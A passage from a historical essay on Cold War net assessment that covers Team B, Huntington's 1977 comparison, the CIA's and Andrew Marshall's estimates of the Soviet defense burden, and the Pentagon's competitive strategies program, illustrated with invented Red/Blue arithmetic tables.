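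Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the team's members were analysts already known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and that their task was to see whether a good case could be made for that view. They had 12 weeks or less. They concluded that the agencies had consistently underestimated the Soviet effort because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In Team B's view, those leaders wanted nuclear superiority, believed that they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might feel that this ability was within their grasp. The team warned that the threat could peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

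Team B did not write a net assessment, although people often cite it in arguments about net assessment. Its members said they had not attempted anything like one and had mentioned American forces only to put certain Soviet programs in perspective. They also complained that the official estimators had slipped implicit net assessments into their own estimates, making the Soviet threat look smaller. Team B's estimate was therefore one-sided, and some of its reasoning was worst-case.

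Team B's treatment of submarines is the clearest example. The agencies had judged that the Soviets had little chance of learning to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B reasonably replied that the chance was not zero, because the Soviets were spending heavily on new detection methods, which Americans did not fully understand. But it then treated the lack of evidence for such a system as a sign of a possible threat, writing that it was "difficult to understand" why none had appeared and suggesting that the Soviets might already have deployed some.

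As far as the record shows, Marshall played a small part in the dispute. Team B thanked him and five others for briefing it. One of the others was Sherman Kent, who had warned against worst-case thinking in the 1960s, so briefing Team B is poor evidence of agreeing with it. Marshall also wrote a paper on the future of the strategic balance that August. Desch nevertheless counts him as a contributor and notes that he shared Team B's interest in how to fight a nuclear war.

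Marshall's theory of Soviet behavior conflicts with Team B's main argument. Marshall and Team B both thought the Soviets judged military power in their own way. But Marshall and Loftus had explained Soviet forces largely as the result of bargaining among parts of the military, whereas Team B saw separate weapons programs as different means to the same objective. Team B criticized the agencies for studying each program in isolation and missing the pattern, but if Marshall's theory was right, there might have been much less of a pattern to find.

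### Which judgments held up

Team B's specific warnings proved inaccurate. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It also overestimated the Backfire's range and the accuracy of two large missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. It worried that the Soviets could quickly turn the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed mainly at Europe and Asia, into an ICBM, but they never did. It thought the civilian economy was not restraining Soviet nuclear forces, at a time when growth in Soviet military spending was slowing.

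Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. He is not neutral, having helped write some of the earlier estimates and later worked on the arms control talks that Team B's members distrusted. But his politics don't affect the bomber count, and much of his evidence on the later estimates comes from a 1989 internal CIA review.

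Team B was partly right about the past. The agencies had badly underestimated Soviet ICBM numbers in the 1960s, and in the early 1970s they tended to underestimate Soviet missile accuracy. But by 1976, when Team B called for more alarming estimates, the agencies were already overestimating the Soviets in other areas. Every year from 1974 to 1986, they overestimated how quickly the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces, and from 1978 to 1985 even their lowest warhead forecasts were too high.

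Its claims about what Soviet leaders wanted are harder to check, though former Soviet officials later gave some relevant testimony in interviews. The official estimators could not settle the matter either. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, Bush told readers of a January 1977 estimate that there was very little hard evidence on Soviet objectives for nuclear forces. The estimate set out two lines of argument without choosing between them.

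The Senate committee examined the procedure and avoided judging who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He thought worst-case analysis was useful but should not be the main basis of an official estimate.

Two senators defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose skeptics to find out why past estimates had gone wrong. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that no one can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. Wallop's argument is good, but it has not helped Team B's case because later evidence on Soviet forces went against Team B.

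According to Garthoff, Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, although it encouraged the military intelligence chiefs, who already held similar views. Its public effect was greater because its conclusions leaked to the press within weeks.

### Huntington's comparison

President Jimmy Carter asked for a comparison of both sides within a month of taking office. On 18 February, the White House's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC-10* (1977) ordered a net assessment and a review of American forces. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist on the NSC staff, ran the net assessment, which covered diplomacy, economics and ideology as well as weapons.

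Huntington (1977), in *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff*, summarized the findings for a meeting on 7 July. The two countries were roughly equal in military power, though strong in different areas, and the United States had a significant lead in most other kinds of national power. Many military trends were moving against the United States, but improvements that it and its allies had already planned would halt or reverse some of them, including those in nuclear forces. He listed American advantages to exploit, such as its economy, technology and many stable alliances.

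This assessment was much less alarming than Team B's a few months earlier. Huntington expected the Joint Chiefs to find it too optimistic about Central Europe and navies, and parts of the State Department to find it too gloomy about Soviet forces. Objections from both directions would suggest that it was not written to please one side, though they would not prove it accurate.

In his August *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, Harold Brown (1977) agreed that the Soviets competed effectively only in military power, though he thought the study too optimistic about Europe. He also pointed out a serious practical flaw in running the two studies at the same time, since the people designing options for American forces never had the net assessment to work from. The assessment may still have influenced how senior officials thought about the rivalry.

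### Who was allowed to compare

In 1978 the Senate committee recommended that the government commission more net assessments. It thought policymakers needed a systematic comparison of Soviet and American strengths, and noted that the intelligence agencies' estimates "are not designed to perform" this function. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, tried to include such comparisons in the estimates anyway, which led to the open split with the military intelligence chiefs in 1979 and 1980.

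The chiefs said that this work belonged to the Pentagon and that Turner's results were misleading about trends and of little use for understanding deterrence. Turner answered that the Pentagon should not control every comparison of its own forces with anyone else's.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. CIA analysts often lacked good data on American forces, as James Carson's undercount of American tanks in 1977 had shown. But the chiefs gave a traditional description of Soviet forces in the estimate, with no comparison of their own. They also gave their view that the nuclear balance had shifted in Moscow's favor, which was itself a judgment about both American and Soviet forces.

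Turner's successor, William Casey, claimed the same right to make comparisons in 1981, and the military chiefs objected again. The agencies settled the matter by leaving net assessments out of the estimates and having the CIA work more closely with Marshall's office. This protected ONA's role, but it also meant that an official who read only the main intelligence estimate on Soviet nuclear forces would not see them compared with American ones.

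### Restraint or a case for more weapons

Comparisons did sometimes correct alarming claims, and civil defense is the best example. Team B, citing a Soviet manual, reported that the Soviets aimed to hold their casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million, and saw no reason they would fail to limit losses to an acceptable level. CIA analysts later calculated that an attack would immediately kill about 85 million people in the Soviet Union if the Soviets had little time to prepare. Even if they filled their shelters and evacuated their cities, there would be about 40 million immediate casualties, including 15 million deaths. The military chiefs still argued that civil defense would strengthen Soviet resolve, but by the end of 1980 the annual estimate covered the subject in a single paragraph, and nobody dissented.

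CIA analysts also tried to see the balance as the Soviets would. In 1988 they used Soviet methods of assessing damage and found that the American ability to retaliate had grown during the 1970s, when many Americans believed the United States was falling behind.

But one of the most alarming claims of the period, the window of vulnerability, also came from comparing the two sides. Analysts compared Soviet warheads with American silos and overestimated the warheads' accuracy. The comparison was also too narrow, because it left out the American submarines and bombers that would survive an attack. On this evidence, comparing the two sides moderated estimates when analysts included all the important forces, but could inflate them when analysts considered only one vulnerable part of the American arsenal.

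The CIA and Huntington's group, rather than Marshall's office, made the comparisons that most clearly reduced alarm. Those comparisons are stronger evidence for net assessment as a method than for the claim that ONA itself acted as a check on nuclear estimates.

A calmer estimate did not necessarily lead to fewer weapons. Brown accepted that the Soviets were strong only militarily, and saw this as a reason to exploit American technology in both nuclear and conventional forces. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, rejected the idea that vulnerable silos put the whole American deterrent at risk. It still recommended placing 100 new MX missiles, each with ten warheads, in Minuteman silos.

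## How large a burden the military was on the Soviet economy

The defense burden is a country's military spending as a share of its economic output. In the early 1970s the CIA put the Soviet burden at 6 to 8 percent. Marshall thought it was much higher, and his biographers Krepinevich and Watts suggest that his search for an accurate figure may have been his most important contribution to American strategy in the last decade of the Cold War. The dispute is an unusual test of whether net assessment restrains worst-case estimates, because this time Marshall argued for a higher number, though a higher burden does not always mean a greater threat.

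### Two ways to get a higher figure

The calculation itself is simple:

defense burden = military spending ÷ total output

Suppose analysts think that a rival, Red, spends 15 units on its military out of an output of 100. Its burden is 15 percent. Later they decide that the burden is really 25 percent. Either of two discoveries could have changed their minds:

| | Spending | Output | Burden | Left for everything else |
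|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15 | 100 | 15% | 85 |
| Red spends more than analysts thought | 25 | 100 | 25% | 75 |
| Red produces less than analysts thought | 15 | 60 | 25% | 45 |

If Red spends more, it may be making a greater military effort. If it instead produces less than analysts had assumed, its forces are the same but the country supporting them is poorer, with only 45 units left, rather than 85, to feed its people, build factories and pay for any future buildup.

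Higher spending may not mean more weapons. Red's arms factories could be wasteful, so that forces the analysts priced at 15 actually cost 25.

### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

The Soviet government published too few economic statistics, and the ones it did publish were too flawed to rely on. James Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history by a former CIA economist, describes how the agency built its own accounts of Soviet output from handbooks, journals and newspapers. To estimate military spending, its analysts priced the forces themselves:

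1. They listed the weapons, units, people and activities that made up the Soviet military in a given year.
2. They estimated what each item would cost in the United States. For a ship or an aircraft, they worked from its size and performance to what American firms would charge to build it. For soldiers, they multiplied the number in each Soviet service by average pay in the matching American one.
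3. They converted many of these dollar costs into rubles, using ratios meant to reflect how efficient Soviet industry was at making each kind of item.
4. They divided the ruble total by their estimate of Soviet output in rubles.

The conversion ratio between rubles and dollars can affect an estimate of the military burden as much as the number of weapons does. Suppose 1,000 Soviet tanks would cost $1 billion to build in the United States. If Soviet factories spend 0.3 rubles to do a dollar's worth of work, the tanks cost 300 million rubles, but at 0.6 rubles they cost 600 million.

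The estimate also depends on the currency used. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense*, an essay on rival measures, gave the Soviet burden as about 8 percent of output in rubles and 11 percent in dollars. Marshall insisted on rubles because the burden is supposed to measure what a country gives up for its military, which he argued could be measured only in the country's own prices.

### Paying conscripts American wages

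The CIA also used its dollar totals to compare the two countries' military efforts. Such a comparison can exaggerate the effort of a country that relies on cheap conscripts.

In an invented example, Blue has 2 million soldiers who cost $20,000 each per year, and it buys $60 billion of equipment. Red has 4 million conscripts who cost 2,000 rubles each, and equipment that would cost $50 billion in Blue's factories. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a dollar's worth of equipment always costs one ruble. In billions, the totals are:

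| Prices used | Blue | Red | Red compared with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 40 + 60 = 100 | 80 + 50 = 130 | 30% more |
| Rubles | 4 + 60 = 64 | 8 + 50 = 58 | 9% less |

Red leads in dollars because the analysts valued its conscripts at Blue's wages. If Red had had to pay those wages, it would probably have drafted fewer conscripts. If Blue raises its soldiers' pay by 50 percent, Red's lead in dollars grows from 30 to 42 percent, even though nothing in Red has changed.

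The gap was smaller in the actual estimates. According to Noren, one comparison for the 1970s showed Soviet defense and space programs to be 36 percent larger than American ones in dollars and 29 percent larger in rubles. More recent calculations for 1973 to 1987 put the Soviet lead in defense at 21 percent in dollars and 7 percent in rubles. The ruble figures are rough because the CIA had no Soviet prices for American weapons.

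Marshall accepted that measuring in dollars would normally make the Soviet effort look larger than measuring in rubles, but he thought the CIA's dollar figures were still too low. American military spending included pensions, and health care and schooling for soldiers' families. The CIA counted such benefits for Soviet soldiers at the much lower Soviet level, so its comparison assigned a higher cost to each American soldier. Marshall was right that this judged the two sides by different standards, but pricing the Soviet benefits at American levels would have moved the Soviet total even further from what the conscripts cost the Soviet Union.

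Pentagon officials relied on the dollar comparisons when they asked Congress for money. Schlesinger warned the armed services committees that if Soviet spending kept growing and American spending kept shrinking, the United States would be in serious trouble. Noren reports that the comparisons lost popularity in the 1980s, when the dollar cost of Soviet programs began to fall below that of American ones, and the CIA eventually dropped them. A comparison that included allies would have been less alarming, since NATO's programs cost 15 percent more than the Warsaw Pact's from 1976 to 1986.

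### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA announced that the Soviet military had been absorbing 11 to 13 percent of output since 1970, not the less than 8 percent it had previously estimated. It now put Soviet spending in 1975 at 55 to 60 billion rubles, up from its figure of 34 billion a year earlier.

The CIA attributed about 90 percent of the near doubling in its estimate to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and only the remainder to larger programs. The estimate for 1975 rose by 23.5 billion rubles, using the middle of the new range. About 2.4 billion of that reflected larger programs, so the CIA thought Soviet programs were roughly 7 percent larger than it had believed.

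Much of the rest came from higher estimates of ruble costs, as with warships. CIA analysts had estimated what Soviet ships would cost to build in American yards, then converted the result to rubles at a ratio that assumed Soviet yards were very efficient. They later found cost-planning figures in unclassified Soviet publications, which implied that the basic ship, without its weapons and electronics, cost more than twice as many rubles as they had thought, though this did not make the ships any more dangerous.

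The CIA said that the revision did not change its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces. For American planners it was, if anything, good news, because the Soviet Union was paying far more than expected for the same military. But Noren describes consternation in the administration and Congress, where senators criticized such large shifts in the estimates. The RAND economist Abraham Becker later called the effect of this and other revisions disastrous, because the public saw them as serious intelligence failures. The announcement came three months before Team B began work.

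Later estimates stayed at the new level or rose. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* found that the burden was almost constant from 1967 to 1977, at 11 to 12 percent on an American definition of defense and 12 to 13 percent on a broader one. By 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that it had risen to between 15 and 17 percent in the early 1980s. The agencies said it rose because military spending had grown faster than the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The American figure in 1986 was 6.7 percent.

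Meanwhile, the CIA had overestimated how fast Soviet military spending was growing. Until 1982 it reported growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that growth in total spending had slowed substantially. Noren says the new figures met strong resistance from senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department because they arrived just as President Reagan's buildup was gathering momentum. The correction came from an internal review of the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces, not from a comparison with American forces.

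### What Marshall wanted to count

Eight months before the 1976 revision, Marshall sent a letter and a 23-page paper to Richard Kaufman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, on the letterhead of the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975). He thought that the Soviet military was much more likely to absorb 10 to 20 percent of output than 6 to 8 percent. He agreed that Soviet arms factories were probably more efficient than civilian ones, but argued that the CIA had exaggerated the difference. He also listed costs that the estimates missed or undercounted:

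- Soviet schools and clubs gave young people military training before they were drafted. The program employed an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 instructors, and its money came from other ministries, membership dues and lotteries as well as from the state.
- Ground and air forces in the Far East, where the Soviet Union was building up along the Chinese border, cost about half as much again as similar forces elsewhere, and could easily have cost twice as much.
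- The government placed some civilian factories in remote areas partly for defense reasons, which made them more expensive to build and run.
- The military took the best scientists and materials, and their prices only partly reflected their quality.
- Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly divided their overhead by labor costs, which shifted some military costs onto civilian products.
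- Earlier estimates had missed about 600,000 military personnel.

Some of these corrections are straightforward. If there were 600,000 more people in uniform, they belong in the total. Others require a judgment about how much of a cost to charge to the military. A factory in Siberia may be safer from bombing, but it may also develop the region, and Marshall acknowledged that parts of the youth training program benefited the civilian economy.

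The count could also be broader than Marshall's. Wolf (1985), in *The Costs of the Soviet Empire*, estimated that the Soviet Union spent an average of about 3.5 percent of output on acquiring, maintaining and expanding its empire between 1971 and 1980. This was equal to 28 percent of military spending, which implies a military burden of about 12.5 percent of output. Adding all of the empire's costs would bring the total to 16 percent, or less if the military figure already included some of them.

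Every item on Marshall's 1975 list concerned spending. He did not challenge the CIA's estimate of Soviet output in that paper, so his higher estimate of the burden at that point reflected a costlier military effort, not a smaller economy.

Marshall also thought that no single percentage could show how long the Soviet Union would keep competing. That depended on how heavy the burden felt to its leaders, and what one official saw as a burden another might see as a benefit. A minister responsible for tractors, for example, would have minded tank production more than a marshal did. If Soviet leaders badly wanted something that the military was crowding out, the burden could feel heavier even as the percentage fell. Until analysts understood this better, he wrote, claims that the burden was great or small would not be persuasive.

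Before the revision, the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* had similarly argued that no single measure of the burden was adequate. It put the military's share at less than 8 percent of output and less than 10 percent of the labor force, but at about 20 to 30 percent of machinery production. The machinery share would have mattered most to a Soviet planner trying to modernize civilian factories, because he needed the same machinery.

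### If the Soviet economy was smaller

Other critics arrived at a higher estimate of the burden by lowering the estimate of Soviet output, without raising the estimate of military spending. Reason's *Revenge of the Skeptics* describes an argument by Richard Ericson, an economist at Columbia University. The Soviet economists Grigorii Khanin and Vasilii Seliunin had calculated much lower growth than official statistics reported. Ericson pointed out that if they were right, Soviet output was only about half to two-thirds of what the CIA believed, and the military burden was between 25 and 30 percent.

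Charles Wolf, the RAND economist who had estimated the costs of the Soviet empire, also thought the CIA had overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. Commenting on Noren's history, he said that Soviet output was at most 30 percent of American output, while the CIA had put it at around 50 percent. He believed that military spending was closer to 25 percent of Soviet output than to the CIA's estimate of 11 to 15 percent.

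A lower estimate of the Soviet economy's size implies a higher military burden only if the CIA had overestimated how much the Soviets actually produced. In that case, if military spending was put at 15 percent of an economy half the size of America's, and the economy was really three-tenths the size, the same spending would be a burden of 25 percent. But if the CIA counted Soviet refrigerators correctly and overestimated what they would sell for in the United States, correcting the error would lower Soviet output in dollars without changing output or the burden in rubles.

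An economy's measured size also depends on whose prices the analyst uses. A CIA comparison for 1955 put Soviet output at 27 percent of American output at ruble prices and 53 percent at dollar prices. The agency usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which for 1955 was 38 percent. The mean is convenient but does not correspond to any real set of prices.

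Noren accepts that the CIA did not allow enough for the poor quality of Soviet goods, and notes that the agency called its comparisons an upper bound. But he thinks realistic adjustments would not bring a ratio of 50 percent below 40 percent. In 1989 the CIA tried a separate method, based on physical indicators, which put output for 1980 at $5,360 per person, compared with $5,600 by the usual method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the CIA made both estimates.

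### How much credit Marshall deserves

According to Desch's review in The National Interest, Krepinevich and Watts believe that Marshall forced a necessary debate about flawed CIA estimates of the Soviet economy and military spending, and that his office's charter and his long tenure allowed him to keep pressing for an accurate figure. In 1975 Marshall asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union felt the strain more and how long each could sustain its forces. Answering those questions required assessing both countries, so the subject suited a net assessor.

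Marshall was also right that the CIA's estimate was too low. The agency's revised figure of 11 to 13 percent fell within his range, though near the bottom. But much of his best evidence came from the intelligence agencies. The CIA had produced the new analysis of ship costs, and the agencies were already assessing information that actual and planned Soviet spending in several years was about double the American estimates. Marshall wrote that the CIA had become much less confident in its low figure. He recognized early that the evidence supported a higher one, but the CIA might well have revised its estimate without him.

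Desch doubts that the CIA was as wrong as the biographers say. He cites an argument, published in the agency's own journal, that CIA publications had made clear by the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economic power. He also says that Marshall consistently believed the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did. The 1975 paper only partly fits that description. In it, Marshall warned that new Soviet weapons were more sophisticated than analysts had assumed, but he also argued that Soviet arms production was less efficient than the CIA thought.

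Desch's most striking evidence is a 1991 letter from Marshall to John Helgerson, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence. Marshall wrote that the agency's cost estimates of Soviet defense programs had been "the major foundation" for his office's work on the balance of military investment, and that defense officials had found that work very useful for describing broad trends. Desch concludes that Marshall was content to use CIA figures when they suited him.

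The letter shows that Marshall's office depended on the agency he criticized, but it does not contradict his criticism. In 1975 he had already said that the trends in the CIA's dollar comparisons seemed reliable while the absolute amounts did not. Both can be true, because a constant error in the amounts does not affect the measured change from year to year. The letter also praises estimates of what Soviet programs cost, and someone can accept those while rejecting the CIA's estimate of Soviet output. A courteous letter to a senior official at another agency may also leave out old disagreements.

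Noren defends the CIA more directly. He argues that without its figures, officials would have had only rival calculations in which Soviet military spending grew by more than 10 percent a year after inflation, and the United States might have spent much more to keep up. If he is right, the CIA's estimates limited American fears even when they were wrong about the level of Soviet spending. But Noren has an interest in defending his former agency's work, and no one can check what Congress would have done without the CIA's figures.

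A panel of outside economists that reported to the House intelligence committee in November 1991 judged most of the CIA's reports on Soviet output accurate, and the agency later quoted that finding against its critics. But James Millar, the panel's chairman, said it had found that the agency's estimates of the military burden rested on thin data and questionable methods.

### What evidence since 1991 can settle

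Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, concludes that the CIA's figures for the size of the Soviet economy were probably too high. He finds the evidence weak, however, for the most extreme criticism, Senator Moynihan's claim that the agency had made the economy look about three times its real size. A country as poor as Moynihan's figure implied could hardly have built the Soviet military. Trachtenberg also shows that CIA analysts had recognized the slowdown in Soviet growth by the mid-1960s. Angus Maddison, an authority on measuring national economies, wrote in 1998 that the agency's estimates of Soviet growth were the best documented and most reasonable available.

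The old figure of 6 to 8 percent was almost certainly too low, since the CIA, Marshall and Wolf all came to reject it. Choosing between 15 and 25 percent is much harder, because even a complete set of Soviet military accounts would list costs at prices that officials had set. A conscript would appear at a few rubles a month, although he might have produced far more in a factory. The CIA tried to correct for this by pricing conscripts at something like a civilian wage, but Marshall doubted that Soviet prices for most other goods were reliable either. Historians would still have to decide what the soldiers, steel and engineers would have been worth in civilian use, and which costs counted as military.

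Marshall returned to the problem with Abram Shulsky in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018). They warned that complex calculations based on poor and possibly manipulated data can look objective and precise, a warning that applies to estimates of 25 percent as well as to estimates of 12 percent. They advised analysts to examine the motives of whoever supplied the data and to look for new sources, even if these were more subjective.

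We also cannot conclude from the burden alone that military spending caused the Soviet collapse. The CIA's last estimates, in 1982 prices, put military spending at 24 percent of output in 1951 and 14 percent in 1959, and the economy grew quickly in that decade. From 1960 to 1990 the share stayed between 14 and 16 percent while growth steadily declined. In his account of the final years, Noren gives more weight to falling energy prices, bad harvests and Gorbachev's contradictory reforms.

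## Cost-imposing strategies and what Soviet officials later said

A high estimate of the Soviet defense burden could reassure American officials, because it meant the Soviet Union was straining to keep up. It could also tempt them to add to the strain, as Marshall had proposed in 1972, more than a year before he opened his office at the Pentagon.

### Marshall's 1972 report

Marshall made the proposal in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a classified report he wrote at RAND for the Air Force. Its summary is available in German translation as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). He believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a long competition in nuclear forces that no arms control agreement would end. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a review written for the Pentagon, calls the rivalry Marshall saw "essentially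 endless".

Marshall assumed that the competition with the Soviet Union would continue indefinitely. As a forecast this was wrong, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but he used it mainly as a planning assumption. A government that expects a showdown soon will spend its money preparing for it, while one that expects an indefinite contest has to ask what each purchase will lead its rival to buy over the next 10 or 20 years. Marshall wanted officials to test the assumption by studying the competition, but he also recommended preparing arguments to convince a wider public that the competition was inevitable, so he probably did not expect the test to change much.

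The summary includes an economic argument against worst-case planning. American planners had a roughly fixed budget in any period. If they spent heavily on protection against unlikely Soviet developments, they would soon have too little left for more likely dangers or for measures that would make Soviet problems worse. Marshall suggested Bayesian methods, which use new evidence to update the probability of each danger, because they would lead to prudent decisions rather than overly conservative ones.

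To compete better, planners were to use lasting American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses. Marshall gave Schlesinger much the same advice in 1973. The United States could no longer lead in every military technology and might gain by letting the Soviets lead in some. In other areas, it could probably make them spend more, leaving them less money for weapons that posed a greater threat to Americans.

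Marshall opposed unilateral restraint. He wrote that a good competitor does not give up weapons that can destroy missile silos in the hope that an opponent who is building them will do the same. He listed stability and a lower risk of accidental war among American goals, but he also told the Air Force that his approach would help it answer critics who opposed new weapons because they might destabilize the arms race.

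### American bombers and Soviet air defenses

Supporters of cost-imposing strategies often point to bombers. According to Andre, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first secretary of defense, cited American bombers' ability to get through Soviet air defenses as a past success. Foreign Policy (2012) reported that a study by Krepinevich and two colleagues at CSBA said the B-1 bomber had forced the Soviets to invest in air defenses "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

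Such a claim is about cause and effect, and the size of the Soviet air defenses cannot establish it. An Air Force colonel, Ekman, in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, describes cost imposition as provoking a response that causes the rival more hardship than it causes the country that started it. In an invented example, Blue spends 20 units on new bombers, and Red spends 100 on air defense over the same years. What matters is how much Red would have spent anyway:

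| Red's air defense spending without the bombers | Extra spending the bombers caused | Red's extra cost for each unit Blue spent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 |

Blue's analysts see Red spending 100 in every case, so they have to estimate the first column, and whether the strategy looks worthwhile or wasteful depends on that estimate. Hardship also depends on wealth. If Red's economy is half the size of Blue's, an extra 10 units hurts Red as much as 20 hurts Blue, so the strategy breaks even in the first row. But Red's new defenses may shoot down some of Blue's bombers, a loss that doesn't appear in Blue's budget.

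In October 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would buy 100 B-1B bombers for $20.5 billion in that year's dollars. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon counted around 10,000 antiaircraft missile launchers, a similar number of radars and more than 1,200 interceptor aircraft in the Soviet air defenses. Historians lack accurate Soviet budget figures for these forces, and any estimate of their cost in dollars has the same pricing problems as the CIA's estimates. An accurate total would still not show how much the B-1 added to Soviet spending.

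The timing casts some doubt on the claim about the B-1. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had made air defense a separate military service and was surrounding Moscow with antiaircraft missiles. The B-1B entered service in 1986, so it cannot have caused most of the air defenses the Soviets had already built, although they knew about earlier versions of the plane from the 1970s.

American bombers as a whole probably did cause much of the Soviet spending on air defense, since they were the main threat to Soviet cities in the early 1950s. But the United States bought them to attack the Soviet Union, and the spending they caused was largely a side effect. Andre quotes Marshall as saying that "little staff work was done" in all the earlier cases he knew of in which officials had tried to shape Soviet spending.

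The case for a causal link is stronger for the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. The United States cut the program back in 1961 and built only two. The Soviets later built more than 1,000 MiG-25 interceptors, whose speed and altitude suited them to chasing such a plane. Aviation historians often describe the MiG-25 as a response to the B-70, though some accounts give more weight to American spy planes.

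Balzer (2024) describes why Marshall expected the Soviets to respond to bombers. Marshall and Loftus had concluded that the German invasion left the Soviets predisposed to spend heavily on air defense, and the Soviet air defense service had a preeminent place in the military. A new American bomber would have given that service a good argument for more money. But a country so predisposed would also have spent a great deal without the new bomber, which makes it harder to prove that the bomber caused the spending.

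### The competitive strategies program

On 5 February 1986 Weinberger announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of the Pentagon's work for the rest of Reagan's presidency. He acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND. Planners were to think at least three moves ahead by choosing an American move that exploited a lasting Soviet weakness, predicting the Soviet response, and preparing a reply. Andre tells the story mostly from the side of the program's supporters. The program's own office paid for his review, and his employer had held contracts on the subject since 1985.

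In July 1987 a 15-person task force began studying a conventional war in Europe. They started with more than 100 Warsaw Pact vulnerabilities, cut the list to 19 of direct military interest, and produced four proposals in three months. One was to attack Soviet air bases with unmanned weapons so that fewer Soviet planes could take off. Another was to prepare large offensives in several parts of the world at once, because the task force believed the Soviets dreaded a long war on many fronts.

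Searching for an enemy's weaknesses carries the opposite danger from worst-case analysis, because people can easily find weaknesses that do not exist. The heads of the intelligence agencies reviewed the four proposals in 1988 and accepted most of the reasoning. But they judged that of the nine weaknesses the plan for offensives on many fronts relied on, three were invalid, five were conditional and one was valid. A committee also tested the proposals with war games and computer simulations. GAO later concluded that the simulations had not clearly validated the strategies.

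The military services had more practical worries. The task force favored missiles, mines and unmanned aircraft, and said little about manned aircraft and the other major systems that the services most wanted to buy. Frank Carlucci, who succeeded Weinberger, had told officials to protect the task force's ideas in their budget plans. On 30 November 1988 the deputy secretary of defense signed a memo that, according to Andre, effectively derailed the program. Andre reports, citing people close to the program, that the services and the Joint Staff were behind the memo. If so, a plan based on Marshall's ideas was defeated by the same kind of bargaining among military organizations that he thought shaped Soviet forces. For most of 1990 the program's office consisted of one officer.

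### Why press a weak rival?

Desch's criticism of Marshall in The National Interest raises the awkward question of why it was so urgent to compete with the Soviet Union if the country was as overburdened as Marshall believed.

Marshall's 1972 report suggests that a poorer country can compete well if it uses its resources better. Marshall thought the Soviets had overtaken the United States in the size of their strategic forces and were catching up in military research, while rising costs threatened to make the competition unaffordable for the United States. Soviet problems gave Americans an opportunity, but they could still fail to use it.

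That answer was stronger in 1972 than in 1986, by which time the CIA had reported that Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in 1976. Carlucci defended the competitive strategies program partly as a sensible way to use scarce American money, an argument that would have held even if the Soviet threat were shrinking. The same facts could also have supported patience. Krepinevich and his colleagues, writing about American strategy in 2012, thought the country's basic resilience favored strategies that played for time or prepared for a long competition.

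An official who learns from a net assessment that a rival is under strain may decide that he can safely wait, or that one more push will work. The assessment cannot settle that choice. He is less afraid in both cases, but the rivalry eases only if he waits.

Supporters of the competitive strategies program argued that pressing the Soviets could make the rivalry safer, because money they spent defending their territory could not buy offensive weapons. But the planners also hoped to make Soviet leaders doubt whether major parts of their forces would work. In 1988 the program's staff drew up lists of Western technologies to protect in arms control talks.

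Cost imposition also works best on a rival that overestimates the threat. A Soviet planner who assumed the worst about the B-1 would have bought many more defenses against it than he needed. Marshall's strategy therefore benefited when Soviet officials engaged in the worst-case thinking that he wanted American officials to give up.

### What Soviet officials said

In the 1990s ONA paid for a study of how well Americans had understood Soviet nuclear strategy, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) wrote it at BDM, the company that had run the office's studies of armies in Europe. John Hines, the senior author, was a former Army officer who had spent about nine years among the government's Soviet analysts. He also used the study's interviews with former Soviet officials in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The study became public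 only when Burr and Savranskaya (2009) of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, posted it with their commentary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

The published interviews are with 21 Soviet officers, officials and analysts and seven Americans, including Marshall. The Soviets included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry; and several people who had designed, tested or modeled nuclear forces. General Andrian Danilevich, who had spent 26 years in sensitive General Staff posts, supplied about a third of the interview pages.

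Hines began the interviews in Moscow in 1990. Many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups, so he used the group meetings to arrange private ones. He asked everyone the same questions where he could, and avoided telling one person what another had said. Some needed three or four years of meetings before they would say anything useful. He compared their answers with lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy and a restricted Soviet military journal.

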